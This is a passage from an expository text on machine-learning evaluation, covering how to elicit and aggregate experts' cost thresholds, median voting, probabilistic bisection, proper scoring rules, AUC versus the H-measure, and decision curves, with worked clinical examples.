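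Dyrland and colleagues argue that accuracy is the natural choice when someone knows nothing about which error is worse, so that ignorance doesn't justify using F1. They simulated many problems with different true values and counted how often each measure put two classifiers in the wrong order. Accuracy did so for 8.7% of pairs, the lowest rate among the common measures they tried. A linear measure with moderately wrong values (errors with a standard deviation of 10% of the range) did so for only 4%. These rates depend on the mix of problems they simulated.

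Their criticism of balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, goes a little too far. They reject it because its weights change with the share of positive cases, but that share is fixed on any one test set. There, balanced accuracy ranks classifiers exactly as a linear measure does with c equal to the share of positives. The ranking is right if the true c happens to equal that share, and balanced accuracy misleads mainly when people reuse it on a different population.

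If an expert's answers fit F1, the developer should find out why before adopting it. The expert may know of a real dependence between cases, or may just have been comparing percentages on a screen.

### Describing a preference and acting on it

Laidlaw and Russell prefer to infer costs from decisions, partly because of the description-experience gap: people choose differently when they read about risks than when they learn about them through experience. People tend to give rare outcomes more weight when they read the odds. A clinician who sees "2 misses" next to "6 misses" on a screen may therefore react more strongly to the difference than they would in daily work, where misses are rare and may come to light months later. Laidlaw and Russell argue that such comparisons are hard to judge in the abstract, so the answers may be biased, and that real decisions may reflect costs more accurately.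 They also point out that decisions are often easier to obtain than an expert's time.

The gap between what people say and what they do is a good reason to distrust their answers, but it doesn't show that their actions reflect what they really want. A clinician who rarely learns of their own missed diagnoses may give them too little weight at work, and a description of the consequences could correct that. Laidlaw and Russell did not compare the two methods on the same people.

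Another advantage of questions over labels is that the expert's beliefs about individual cases don't affect the estimate. The clinician with c = 0.2 who overestimates the odds of disease labels films as if c were 0.11. Metric elicitation would find 0.2, because a confusion matrix already gives the true outcomes and the clinician doesn't have to estimate them. If questions and labels give different values of c for the same expert, mistaken beliefs or the description-experience gap could explain the difference.

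### What happened when people tried it

Ali and colleagues describe their study as the first practical implementation of metric elicitation. Ten people compared classifiers for diagnosing breast cancer, based on a dataset of 699 cases. The screen showed two confusion matrices side by side as flow charts and bar charts, with the numbers scaled to 100 patients. Once the search narrowed c to an interval of less than 0.05, participants answered 15 more questions about random pairs, without being told that the purpose had changed.

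The estimates of c ranged from 0.03 to 0.36, so the most cautious participants treated a missed cancer as about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and the least cautious as 1.8 times as bad. Six of the ten participants had estimates of 0.125 or 0.141. On average, the estimated measures predicted 91% of a participant's answers to the extra questions. The figure was 73% for one participant and at least 87% for the others.

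Ali and colleagues had nothing to compare this result with, and they acknowledge that this makes it impossible to know how well the method works. Every participant thought that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, so a rule that always picked the classifier with fewer misses might also have predicted many of the answers. The close agreement among six participants may be partly due to the small dataset, because with only about 350 test cases, neighbouring thresholds can produce identical matrices. The participants were also graduates aged 25 to 28 rather than medical experts. Five reported no knowledge of healthcare, and two reported some.

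The interviews are more informative. No participant could say with full confidence how many times worse a missed cancer was, and the participants agreed that comparing matrices was easier than giving a number. Ali and colleagues take this as support for their method. It could equally mean that the participants had no settled number and formed a preference as they went along, in which case a different display might have produced a different c. The participants also asked for a description of what each error would mean for a patient, and for percentages such as the share of cancers found. Ali and colleagues recommend both, and suggest asking future participants to guess how many times worse a missed cancer is, so that researchers can check whether the comparisons predict choices better than the guess.

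### Asking how cautious a classifier should be

Some classifiers may return several classes when they are unsure, such as "shirt or coat" for a blurry photograph. This creates a different trade-off, between being right and being specific. In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (September 2026), Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten propose a way to ask users how they would balance the two.

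They give a prediction no value if it leaves out the true class. If it includes the true class and contains n classes in total, its value is

(θ + (1 − θ)/n) / n,

where θ is between 1 and 3 and measures how much the user likes caution. A correct single answer is always worth 1. A correct pair is worth (θ + 1)/4, which rises from 0.5 at θ = 1 to 1 at θ = 3. This leads to a rule much like the threshold for two classes. At θ = 1.4, a correct pair is worth 0.6, and the classifier should prefer a pair to a single answer when the second most likely class is more than two-thirds as probable as the first. At θ = 2.2, a quarter is enough.

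Each question halves the remaining range of θ. For example, a correct pair is worth 0.75 at θ = 2, so to test that value the analyst needs two classifiers that tie when a pair is worth that much. The first might give a correct single answer 80% of the time. The second might give a correct single answer 65% of the time and a correct pair 20% of the time, which also scores 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80. A user who prefers the second, more cautious classifier has a θ above 2.

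Lopes de Souza and colleagues doubt that people can judge such percentages, especially those who know little about classification. Their program instead picks real cases on which the two classifiers tie and shows the user both sets of predictions next to the correct answers. In tests on six datasets, each question needed 4 to 12 cases, and the search converged on the θ of a simulated user, but no real users have tried the program yet.

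Concrete cases may bring the preferences people describe closer to the ones they act on, but they include details that the formula ignores. As Lopes de Souza and colleagues note, a user may find "car, truck or bus" more helpful than "car or cat" for a picture of a car, though it is less specific. A user may also prefer a wrong answer with several classes to a wrong answer with one, because the longer list signals doubt. The formula gives both wrong answers a value of zero, so a user's reaction to either would distort the estimate of θ.

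## How can conflicting labels from a group be turned into one threshold?

Each expert has their own cost parameter, c, but a hospital that buys one classifier needs a single number to score it with. Suppose the experts agree on q(x), the probability that a case is truly positive, and differ only in c. Their values of c then order them from the one who worries most about missed cases to the one who worries most about false alarms. Majority voting works unusually well when people differ along a single dimension, and here it leads to the median expert's choice, whether the group votes on cases, on thresholds or on classifiers.

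### Voting on cases

An expert labels a case positive when q(x) is at or above their cost parameter c, so the positive votes on a case come from the experts with the lowest c. In a group with an odd number of members, these votes form a majority exactly when they include the vote of the expert with the median c. The majority label therefore always matches that expert's label. For the three clinicians with cost parameters of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the majority label is positive when q(x) is at least 0.2.

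The number of positive votes required for treatment determines which member's threshold the group uses. If one vote is enough, the hospital in effect uses the lowest threshold, 0.1, and if the vote must be unanimous, it uses the highest, 0.6. In a group with an even number of members, cases between the two middle thresholds get a tied vote, and the labels don't show where between them the group's threshold should lie.

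The majority labels are still a poor substitute for the true classes, since they reflect the middle clinician's threshold rather than who is sick. But the hospital can infer a value of c from them and use it in a linear measure to score classifiers against the true classes from follow-up tests.

### Voting on thresholds

The experts could also vote on the threshold itself. If f is the density of q across the cases, an expert with cost parameter c expects a threshold t to cost, per case,

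L(t) = c ∫ₜ¹ (1 − q) f(q) dq + (1 − c) ∫₀ᵗ q f(q) dq.

The first integral is the share of cases that become false alarms and the second is the share that become misses. Raising t slightly turns the cases at q = t from positive to negative. For each such case this saves c(1 − t) in expected false alarms and adds (1 − c)t in expected misses, so the derivative is

L′(t) = f(t) × [(1 − c)t − c(1 − t)] = f(t)(t − c).

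The expected loss is lowest when the threshold equals the expert's c, and it grows as the threshold moves away from c in either direction. Social choice theorists, who study how groups make decisions, call preferences of this shape single-peaked.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when all preferences are single-peaked along the same line, the median favourite can't lose a majority vote. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives a short proof. If m is the median threshold and t is any higher threshold, everyone whose c is at or below m prefers m, because their loss only grows between m and t. These people are a majority, so m wins. The same argument with the directions reversed covers any lower threshold. The median is therefore a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. (If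 no case has a probability between m and t, the two thresholds give the same labels and the vote is a tie.) In a group with an even number of members, no threshold can beat any of those between the two middle ones.

The table applies this to the three clinicians' 1,000 films, assuming probabilities are spread evenly within each of the four groups of films. It shows how much worse each threshold is for each clinician than their own favourite, with the penalties for a false alarm and a miss scaled to sum to 1.

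| Threshold | Clinician at 0.1 | Clinician at 0.2 | Clinician at 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 40 | 0 | 110 |

The median threshold of 0.2 beats each of the others by two votes to one. But 0.3 would give a lower total loss, because it reduces the third clinician's loss by more than it increases the combined loss of the other two.

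### Voting on classifiers

Hospitals more often have to choose between different classifiers than between thresholds for the same one. For an expert with a linear measure, a classifier's score can be rearranged as

misses + c × (false alarms − misses).

As c goes from 0 to 1, this traces a straight line from the number of misses to the number of false alarms. Drummond and Holte (2005) compare classifiers by drawing such lines in *Cost Curves*. In their simplest plots, both errors count equally and the share of positive cases varies instead of c, but the algebra is the same. One example uses Japanese credit applications to compare a decision tree with a one-rule classifier. The lines cross where 44.5% of the cases are positive, and the tree makes fewer errors below that point while the single rule makes fewer above it.

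Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the experts are ordered by c, those who prefer classifier A to classifier B are all at one end. If the median expert prefers A, so does everyone on at least one side of the median, and those experts and the median expert together form a majority. This holds for every pair, so the majority ranks any set of classifiers as the median expert does.

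Elkind and colleagues credit the general form of this result to Rothstein, who proved it in 1991 for what economists call single-crossing preferences. The standard example is income tax, where if one voter prefers a higher rate to a lower one, everyone who earns less should too. In *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, Gans and Smart (1996) showed that several conditions economists had proposed for well-behaved majority votes either imply single-crossing or are equivalent to it.

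The result rules out cycles, a well-known failure of majority voting. If three voters rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the group has no consistent ranking. This can't happen when experts differ only in c, because the majority agrees with the median expert, whose ranking has no cycles.

Suppose the hospital adds a third classifier to the two it was considering.

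| | Misses | False alarms | Score at c = 0.1 | Score at c = 0.2 | Score at c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 2 | 20 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Second classifier | 6 | 5 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Third classifier | 4 | 10 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Each clinician prefers a different classifier, so counting first choices gives a three-way tie. Pairwise votes break the tie. The third classifier beats each of the others by two votes to one, and the first beats the second by the same margin. The clinician at 0.2 ranks the classifiers in the same order.

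Black's theorem alone wouldn't have given the whole ranking. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters with single-peaked preferences rank four options as a-b-c-d, b-c-d-a and c-b-a-d. The majority's ranking is b-c-a-d, which matches no voter's ranking. The median voter's favourite comes first, but different voters can be in the middle when the group compares the remaining options.

Experts voting on classifiers don't have to agree on q(x), because a confusion matrix based on follow-up tests already contains the outcomes. But they must use linear measures, and there must be only one trade-off for them to disagree about. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that Black's conclusion doesn't extend to options that differ in more than one dimension. With three or more classes, the experts can disagree about several trade-offs.

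### Why not use the mean?

The mean seems at least as natural as the median. For the clinicians it is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3 = 0.30. The three derivatives sum to f(t)(3t − 0.9), which is zero at t = 0.30, so the mean is the threshold with the lowest total loss.

But that total adds one person's losses to another's, so the result depends on the unit of loss. The scale used so far makes each clinician's two losses sum to 1. It would be just as reasonable to set the loss from a missed case to 1 and ask how bad a false alarm is in comparison. The clinicians would then answer 0.11, 0.25 and 1.5, which average 0.62, so c = 0.62/1.62, or about 0.38. If the loss from a false alarm is set to 1 instead, they would rate a missed case at 9, 4 and 0.67, which average 4.56, so c = 1/5.56, or about 0.18.

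| Scale | c from averaging the costs | Weight of the clinician at 0.1 relative to the one at 0.6 | Best of the three classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two costs sum to 1 | 0.30 | 1 | Second |
| A missed case costs 1 | 0.38 | 0.44 | Second |
| A false alarm costs 1 | 0.18 | 6 | Third |

All three rows describe the same clinicians with the same opinions, but give them different weights. Setting the cost of a miss at 1 for everyone makes the clinician at 0.6 appear to consider false alarms terrible and to have more at stake overall than the others. If the cost of a false alarm is set at 1 instead, the clinician at 0.1 appears to have the most at stake. Averaging the logarithms of the cost ratios avoids choosing which error costs 1 and gives a c of about 0.26, but this is also a choice of scale.

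Labels cannot show which scale is right, however many are collected. If a clinician came to regard both errors as ten times as bad as before, c and every label would stay the same. The labels show how one person compares two harms, but taking a mean also requires knowing how one person's harm compares with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists preferences and welfare as separate kinds of input to a collective decision, and taking the mean treats preferences as if they were welfare. The mean would be sensible if the hospital had a common unit from another source, such as months of life lost, and the experts were giving their estimates in that unit.

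The median needs no common unit, because switching between these scales can change the spacing between experts or reverse their order, but the same expert stays in the middle. Here the middle clinician thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the group's c is 0.20. This advantage disappears when an even-numbered group averages its two middle members. If a fourth clinician has a c of 0.7, the middle two have c values of 0.2 and 0.6, and averaging them gives a c of 0.40, 0.47 or 0.30, depending on which of the three scales is used.

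The median is robust, but it ignores how far away the other thresholds are. If the third clinician moved from 0.6 to 0.95, and so considered a false alarm 19 times as bad as a miss, the group's threshold would still be 0.2, while that clinician's extra loss on the 1,000 films would grow from 40 to about 141. A stable minority can be overruled every time in this way, however strongly it feels. But one person with extreme views can't pull the whole group toward them, and exaggerating one's views doesn't help either (see the section below).

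A voting rule can partly account for how strongly people feel without measuring it. In *Optimal Voting Rules*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2016) look for the rule with the highest expected total welfare when preferences are both single-peaked and single-crossing. They find that the group can vote on the options in sequence, with a different majority required for each. The required majorities depend on what is known in advance about how preferences are distributed. For example, a hospital might know from earlier panels that clinicians above the median tend to be far above it, while those below tend to be close to it. It could then require more than a simple majority to adopt a low threshold. The hospital would still have to justify its choice of a common unit for clinicians' welfare, because welfare can't be added up without one.

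### Treating the group as one expert

If each expert labels enough cases, the analyst can estimate each expert's c separately and take the median. Often this isn't possible, because many people label a few cases each or the dataset doesn't record who gave which label. In *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, Robertson and colleagues show how to use the pooled labels instead, by treating the group as a single expert who draws a new threshold for each case.

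Let V(q) be the share of positive votes on cases whose probability is q. If the experts differ only in their threshold c, V(q) is the share of experts whose c is at most q, so V is the cumulative distribution function of the thresholds. For the three clinicians, V is 0 below 0.1, one-third from 0.1, two-thirds from 0.2, and 1 from 0.6 upwards. A plot of V therefore shows how the group's thresholds are spread, and the median threshold is where the curve crosses one-half. A hospital that wants a two-thirds majority for a positive label can use the probability at which the curve reaches two-thirds.

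The method is "cooperative" because the analyst chooses which cases to show, and the expert knows that the aim is to teach the analyst a threshold. If an expert's ordinary labels would lead to the wrong threshold, the expert may label some cases differently than they would in practice to steer the estimate. Robertson and colleagues prove that if every threshold is equally likely beforehand and every answer is exact, the best strategy is to keep halving the range of possible thresholds.

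To find the majority's threshold in this way, the analyst first shows the three clinicians a film with a probability of 0.5, and two of them call it positive. The threshold is therefore at most 0.5, so the analyst next shows them a film at 0.25. The majority calls that positive too, but calls the next two films, at 0.125 and 0.1875, negative. After four films, the threshold is between 0.1875 and 0.25, so the midpoint, 0.219, is within about 0.03 of it.

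| Largest error in c | Cases the analyst must choose, if every answer is exact | Random cases that suffice (95% confidence, even spread of q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 369 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 3,689 |

The search needs far fewer labels than random sampling because most random cases are far from the threshold, where the expert's label is easy to predict. However, it needs available cases close to each probability the search selects. If three clinicians each label four films, the analyst collects twelve labels. The same number would have been enough for three separate searches, which would have found each clinician's threshold, so pooling makes most sense for large or anonymous groups.

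### When the votes are noisy

Plain halving can't recover from a wrong answer, so Robertson and colleagues use probabilistic bisection, a method from the 1960s that keeps every threshold in play:

1. Start with a belief about the threshold that is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Show a case whose probability is the median of the current belief.
3. If the answer is "positive", multiply the belief at all lower thresholds by 2α and at all higher ones by 2(1 − α), where α is the probability that an answer is right. If the answer is "negative", do the reverse.
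4. Repeat, and take the median of the final belief as the estimate.

The paper's pseudocode swaps the two updates in step 3, though its text gives the right direction. Suppose α is 0.8, the true threshold is 0.2, and the first answer, at 0.5, is mistakenly "negative". The belief shifts upwards, and the next case is at 0.69. Two correct answers, at 0.69 and 0.57, bring the search back to 0.49. After the same mistake, plain halving would never test a case below 0.5 again.

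A fixed α is unrealistic for a group. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016) explain in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* that in many applications, the probability of a correct answer gets closer to one half as the search approaches its target. In a large group with a smooth spread of thresholds, a case just above the median threshold gets just over half of the votes, so one randomly chosen member's label gives almost no information about where the median lies.

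Their remedy is to keep asking at the same point until one side has a convincing lead. After m votes, the analyst stops if the difference between positive and negative votes is at least

√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ)),

and then treats the leading side as a single answer, which is wrong with a probability of at most γ/2. The table shows roughly how many votes this takes with γ = 0.1, based on when the average lead reaches the required level.

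| Share of the group on the larger side | Votes needed at that point |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 75% | 50 |
| 60% | 420 |
| 55% | 2,000 |

More efficient tests exist, but Frazier and colleagues consider them hard to use in practice. They prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of points tested. But each point takes more votes than the last, so the error shrinks slightly more slowly than one over the square root of the total number of votes, and halving it takes roughly four times as many votes. The "exponential improvement" in Robertson and colleagues' abstract therefore applies to an expert who is consistent or makes mistakes at a constant rate, but not to a group whose opinions vary smoothly around the median.

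Even a better search method would need many votes. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study the same problem with coins in place of cases. Given n coins in order of their probability of landing heads, the task is to find where that probability crosses a target value, to within ε. Earlier work had shown that the number of flips needed grows in proportion to log(n)/ε², and Gretta and Price find nearly the best possible constant. For the hospital, ε would be the error in the vote share. Halving it takes four times as many votes, while doubling the number of films adds only a few.

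This problem arises when the votes are a sample from a larger group. If a panel of three is the whole group, the hospital can ask all of them about each film and get the exact majority.

### Tests on simulated and real experts

Robertson and colleagues simulated an expert who gives the wrong label a quarter of the time, a group of experts with varying thresholds, and an expert who slightly misjudges the probabilities. With 30 queries per estimate, their search converged on the threshold faster than the basic method of fitting one threshold to a fixed set of labels. It also approximately recovered the shape of the vote-share curve.

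However, the members of each simulated group hardly disagreed. Their thresholds came from distributions with a standard deviation of about 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.22 for the three clinicians. Robertson and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may not work in ranges that contain few experts' thresholds. The worst case would be two equal camps, one with thresholds at 0.1 and the other at 0.6. Every film between those values would split the group evenly, so the test for a convincing lead might never end.

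The breast cancer test in the same paper is even less informative about groups, because its simulated experts differed in which features they saw, not in how they weighed the two errors. The "true" threshold was the one the basic method found from the whole training set.

Medical researchers have estimated thresholds from real clinicians' decisions, though without this kind of search. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, used physicians' treatment recommendations because physicians have proved poor at estimating the probabilities that a threshold requires. They developed the method with ocular hypertension (raised pressure in the eye) in mind, after a large trial had identified new risk factors for it.

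*The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* gives thresholds for a whole group of clinicians, based on their decisions about described patients. They began to order a test when the probability of influenza reached about 24%, and to treat without one at about 63%. When they also had the result of a home test, the figures were 26% and 59%. The group's c should lie somewhere between the testing and treatment thresholds, because a clinician who can order a test will do so in the doubtful range on both sides of c. The confidence interval for the 63% treatment threshold, 58.3% to 65.3%, measures how precisely the study estimated a single threshold for the group, not how much the clinicians differed from one another. It could be just as narrow if the group were divided between two different thresholds.

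### Slips and real disagreement look alike

Pooled labels can't show whether a group's members have different thresholds or make random mistakes. An expert who makes random mistakes behaves like one whose threshold varies at random, and so does a group whose members have different thresholds. Both can therefore produce the same vote shares at every probability.

In one hypothetical large pool of experts, everyone has a c of 0.2 but gives the wrong label a quarter of the time. In a second large pool, nobody makes mistakes, but only half have a c of 0.2, while a quarter call every case positive and a quarter call every case negative.

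| | Careless pool | Divided pool |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels on cases below 0.2 | 25% | 25% |
| Positive labels on cases at or above 0.2 | 75% | 75% |
| Two experts disagree about a case | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| An expert disagrees with their own earlier label | 37.5% | 0% |

Only the last row differs between the pools, and to fill it in, the analyst must know who gave each label and show some cases twice. This example is extreme, but milder ones have the same problem. A single clinician whose threshold is 0.1 on a third of days, 0.2 on another third and 0.6 on the rest produces the same pooled labels as the three clinicians together.

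The distinction matters little for finding the median. The curve crosses one-half at 0.2 in both pools, and it would do so for any rate of slips below 50%, provided that slips in both directions are equally common. Slips distort the mean more easily. The thresholds implied by the labels average 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.35 in both pools, although everyone in the careless pool has a c of 0.2.

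Slips in one direction can move the median too. Suppose the three clinicians each overlook the signs of disease on 30% of films, whatever the probability of disease, and label those films negative. On films with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, the share of positive labels falls from 67% to 0.7 × 67%, or 47%. Most of the pooled labels are then negative up to 0.6, so the analyst puts the group's threshold at 0.6 instead of 0.2. A false alarm appears to be one and a half times as bad as a miss, when the middle clinician believes that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Showing each clinician a few clear-cut positive films would expose the problem, since none would knowingly call a film at 0.95 negative.

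## Can one measure serve experts who each keep their own threshold?

A single threshold for the whole group forces some experts to act against their own view of how serious false positives are relative to false negatives. If each clinician treats their own patients, the classifier can instead report a probability, and each clinician can act on it at their own threshold. The hospital then scores the classifier by averaging the resulting losses over the clinicians.

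Suppose the classifier gives a film a probability of 0.15 and the patient turns out to have the disease. The clinician with a threshold of 0.1 calls the film positive and has no loss. The clinicians at 0.2 and 0.6 call it negative, and each has a loss of 1 − c for the miss, which is 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. The mean loss is (0 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = 0.4. If the patient had been healthy, only the clinician at 0.1 would have made a mistake, and the mean loss would have been 0.1/3, or about 0.03.

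The table shows the expected losses on the clinicians' 1,000 films if the classifier reports the correct probability for every film.

| Threshold used | Clinician at 0.1 | Clinician at 0.2 | Clinician at 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each clinician's own | 51 | 72 | 76 | 199 |
| 0.2 for everyone (the median) | 61 | 72 | 116 | 249 |
| 0.3 for everyone (the mean) | 68.5 | 74.5 | 98.5 | 241.5 |

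The total loss is 21% higher with the best common threshold than when each clinician keeps their own. The measure also penalises a classifier that reports vote shares, although that classifier would score perfectly against soft labels. The clinicians with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 would act on inflated probabilities, and the total loss would rise to 249.

### From evenly spread thresholds to the Brier score

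A developer who doesn't know who will use the classifier can make the simple assumption that users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let s be the classifier's reported probability.

- If the case is positive, everyone with a threshold above s misses it. The average loss is the integral of 1 − c from s to 1, which is (1 − s)²/2.
- If the case is negative, everyone with a threshold at or below s raises a false alarm. The average loss is the integral of c from 0 to s, which is s²/2.

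If y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, both results equal (y − s)²/2. The mean of (y − s)² over the test cases is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The average loss is therefore half the Brier score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives the same derivation with both costs doubled, which yields the full Brier score and the same rankings.

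### Every honest score implies a spread of thresholds

Thresholds need not be evenly spread. If threshold c gets weight w(c), and the case is positive with probability q, the expected loss from reporting s is

(1 − q) ∫₀ˢ c w(c) dc + q ∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc.

Its derivative with respect to s is w(s)(s − q), so the loss falls until s reaches q and rises after that, and no report does better than the honest one, q. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The average over the three clinicians is proper but not strictly proper, because any report from 0.1 up to just below 0.2 leads them to the same three decisions.

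Conversely, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for two classes is a weighted average of losses at different thresholds. Schervish (1989) showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that his method of comparing forecasters covers all proper scoring rules and all simple problems with two possible decisions. Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore means choosing how much each threshold counts. Levinstein (2017) concludes in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right rule for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face.

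The Manhattan distance can reward false certainty, so it is not proper, and no set of weights on thresholds produces it. Cross-entropy (the log score) is proper. It weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. The choice of weights can change which classifier scores best. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared four forecasts of solar flares. The Korean forecast had a better Brier score than the one from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its log score was infinite because it had given zero probability to something that happened. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin".

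Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the loss at every threshold before averaging. If one classifier has a lower loss throughout, every expert should prefer it and the weights don't matter. The American forecast had a lower loss than the Korean one at every threshold. If the hospital knows its three clinicians' thresholds, it only has to check those three points on the plot.

When the curves cross, the hospital can base the weights on its own experts' votes, since the share of positive votes at each probability shows how their thresholds are spread. Without such data, developers have to choose the weights by judgment. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which scores AI agents' estimates of their own chances of success, gives more weight to low thresholds in one of its measures. This penalises overconfidence in attempts that fail, since overconfidence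 can delay a handover to a person.

### The dispute over the area under the ROC curve

Many researchers avoid choosing weights by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The ROC curve plots the share of positive cases found against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. *Measuring classification performance* (Anagnostopoulos, Hand and Adams, 2024) reports that more than 6,000 journal papers a year use the AUC.

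Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that the AUC does contain weights, and that they differ from one classifier to the next. Suppose a classifier is calibrated and users choose the best threshold for their costs. Now average the loss over cost parameters drawn from the classifier's own scores, so that c is 0.3 as often as the classifier reports 0.3. If p is the share of positive cases, the average loss is

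2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC).

This is because a share c of the cases with score c are positive. Weighting the false alarms at threshold c by c then amounts to drawing a random positive case with that score and counting the negative cases above it. For the misses, the weighting means drawing a random negative case and counting the positive cases below it. Each calculation gives the chance that a negative case outranks a positive one, which is 1 − AUC.

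Ranking classifiers by AUC is thus equivalent to assuming a different group of users for each. For a classifier that reports the correct probabilities on the 1,000 films, AUC gives 40% of the weight to clinicians with thresholds below 0.1, because 40% of the scores are that low. For a classifier that gives every patient the average risk of 29%, AUC puts all the weight on a threshold of 0.29. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers without regard to units. In one of his constructed examples, two classifiers have an AUC of 0.75, but AUC puts about 70% of the weight on c = 0.5 for one and none there for the other.

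Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. It is

H = 1 − L/L_max,

where L is the classifier's average loss and L_max is the average loss of a classifier that cannot tell the classes apart. Hand preferred weights chosen by someone who knows the problem, but proposed 6c(1 − c) as a default. It peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends, since few people care about only one kind of error. On data about bank customers, a classifier based on personal details had a lower AUC than one based on finances (0.567 against 0.591) but a higher H (0.038 against 0.035). Both classifiers were barely better than chance, so the example shows that the measures can disagree but not that the difference mattered to the bank.

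In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) later moved the default peak to the share of positive cases. For the films, that share is 0.29, which makes a miss about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The change suits fraud detection, where missing the rare class is usually the worse error, but a disease's prevalence is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

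*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) replied that Hand's objection depends on users choosing the best threshold. Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. Flach and colleagues instead use the score of a randomly chosen test case as the threshold and draw c independently from a uniform distribution. The expected loss then depends on the classifier only through its AUC, and the weights on c are the same for all classifiers. They add that the H-measure is a variant of the area under Drummond and Holte's cost curve, and that its default weights are as arbitrary as uniform ones.

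Both sides have the mathematics right, but they describe different users. In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (2021), Hand and Anagnostopoulos object that if the threshold is unrelated to c, the relative weight of the two kinds of error, only the average c matters, and a user would do better to find the best threshold for that average than to draw thresholds at random. They accept that choosing by rank makes sense when a screening programme can follow up only a set proportion of people. But experts who keep their own thresholds choose them according to how they weigh the errors, so the objection applies to them.

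Another weakness of the AUC for such experts is that it depends only on the order of the scores. If a classifier halved every correct probability, its AUC would stay the same. But the clinician with a threshold of 0.6 would never call a film positive, and the three clinicians' total loss would rise from 199 to 259.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers often show the result at each threshold instead of averaging. Their measure, net benefit, is

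(true positives − false positives × c/(1 − c)) / number of cases.

A decision curve plots it against the threshold, usually next to the result of treating everyone. The table gives three points on the curve for the classifier that reports correct probabilities on the 1,000 films.

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Net benefit | Net benefit of calling every film positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
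| 0.1 | 270 | 330 | 0.233 | 0.211 |
| 0.2 | 240 | 160 | 0.200 | 0.113 |
| 0.6 | 160 | 40 | 0.100 | −0.775 |

The clinician with a threshold of 0.1 gains little from the classifier, because calling every film positive is nearly as good. Calling every film positive would do very badly for the clinician with a threshold of 0.6, and an average over the two clinicians would hide this difference.

Critics of the Brier score, led by Assel, argued in 2017 that it averages over thresholds no clinician would consider. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, answer by averaging only over a plausible range from a to b. In their method, any score below a counts as a and any score above b counts as b, since differences outside the range change nobody's decision. The average loss is then

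[mean of (y − s′)² − mean of (y − y′)²] / (2(b − a)),

where s′ and y′ are the score and the true class after this adjustment. (Their version leaves out the 2, which doesn't affect rankings.)

They tested this on the decision to prescribe tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Guidelines and earlier studies put the threshold at a cancer risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Of four models, the one tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others). But averaged over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, it had the lowest loss, about 18% below the others. The experts disagreed about the threshold only within this narrow range, so choosing a model by the ordinary Brier score, which covers all thresholds, would have given them a worse one.

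Flores and colleagues also explain that averaging different people's losses makes sense when they agree on how bad the untreated disease is. Patients considering treatment for prostate cancer, for example, may agree on this but differ over living with the side effects. Suppose untreated disease does a harm of 1 to everyone, and treatment does a harm of c to a patient whether or not they needed it. A needless treatment then does c more harm than the right decision, and a missed disease does 1 − c more, which are the losses used here. Net benefit instead values every needed treatment at 1, even for patients who dread the side effects, so its average over different patients is harder to interpret. If experts also disagree about how bad the disease is, adding up their losses requires a common scale of harm, as taking their mean threshold did.

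The table simplifies their advice on which measure to use.

| | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain or varied |
|---|---|---|
| Each case decided separately | Net benefit | Brier score or log score, over a plausible range |
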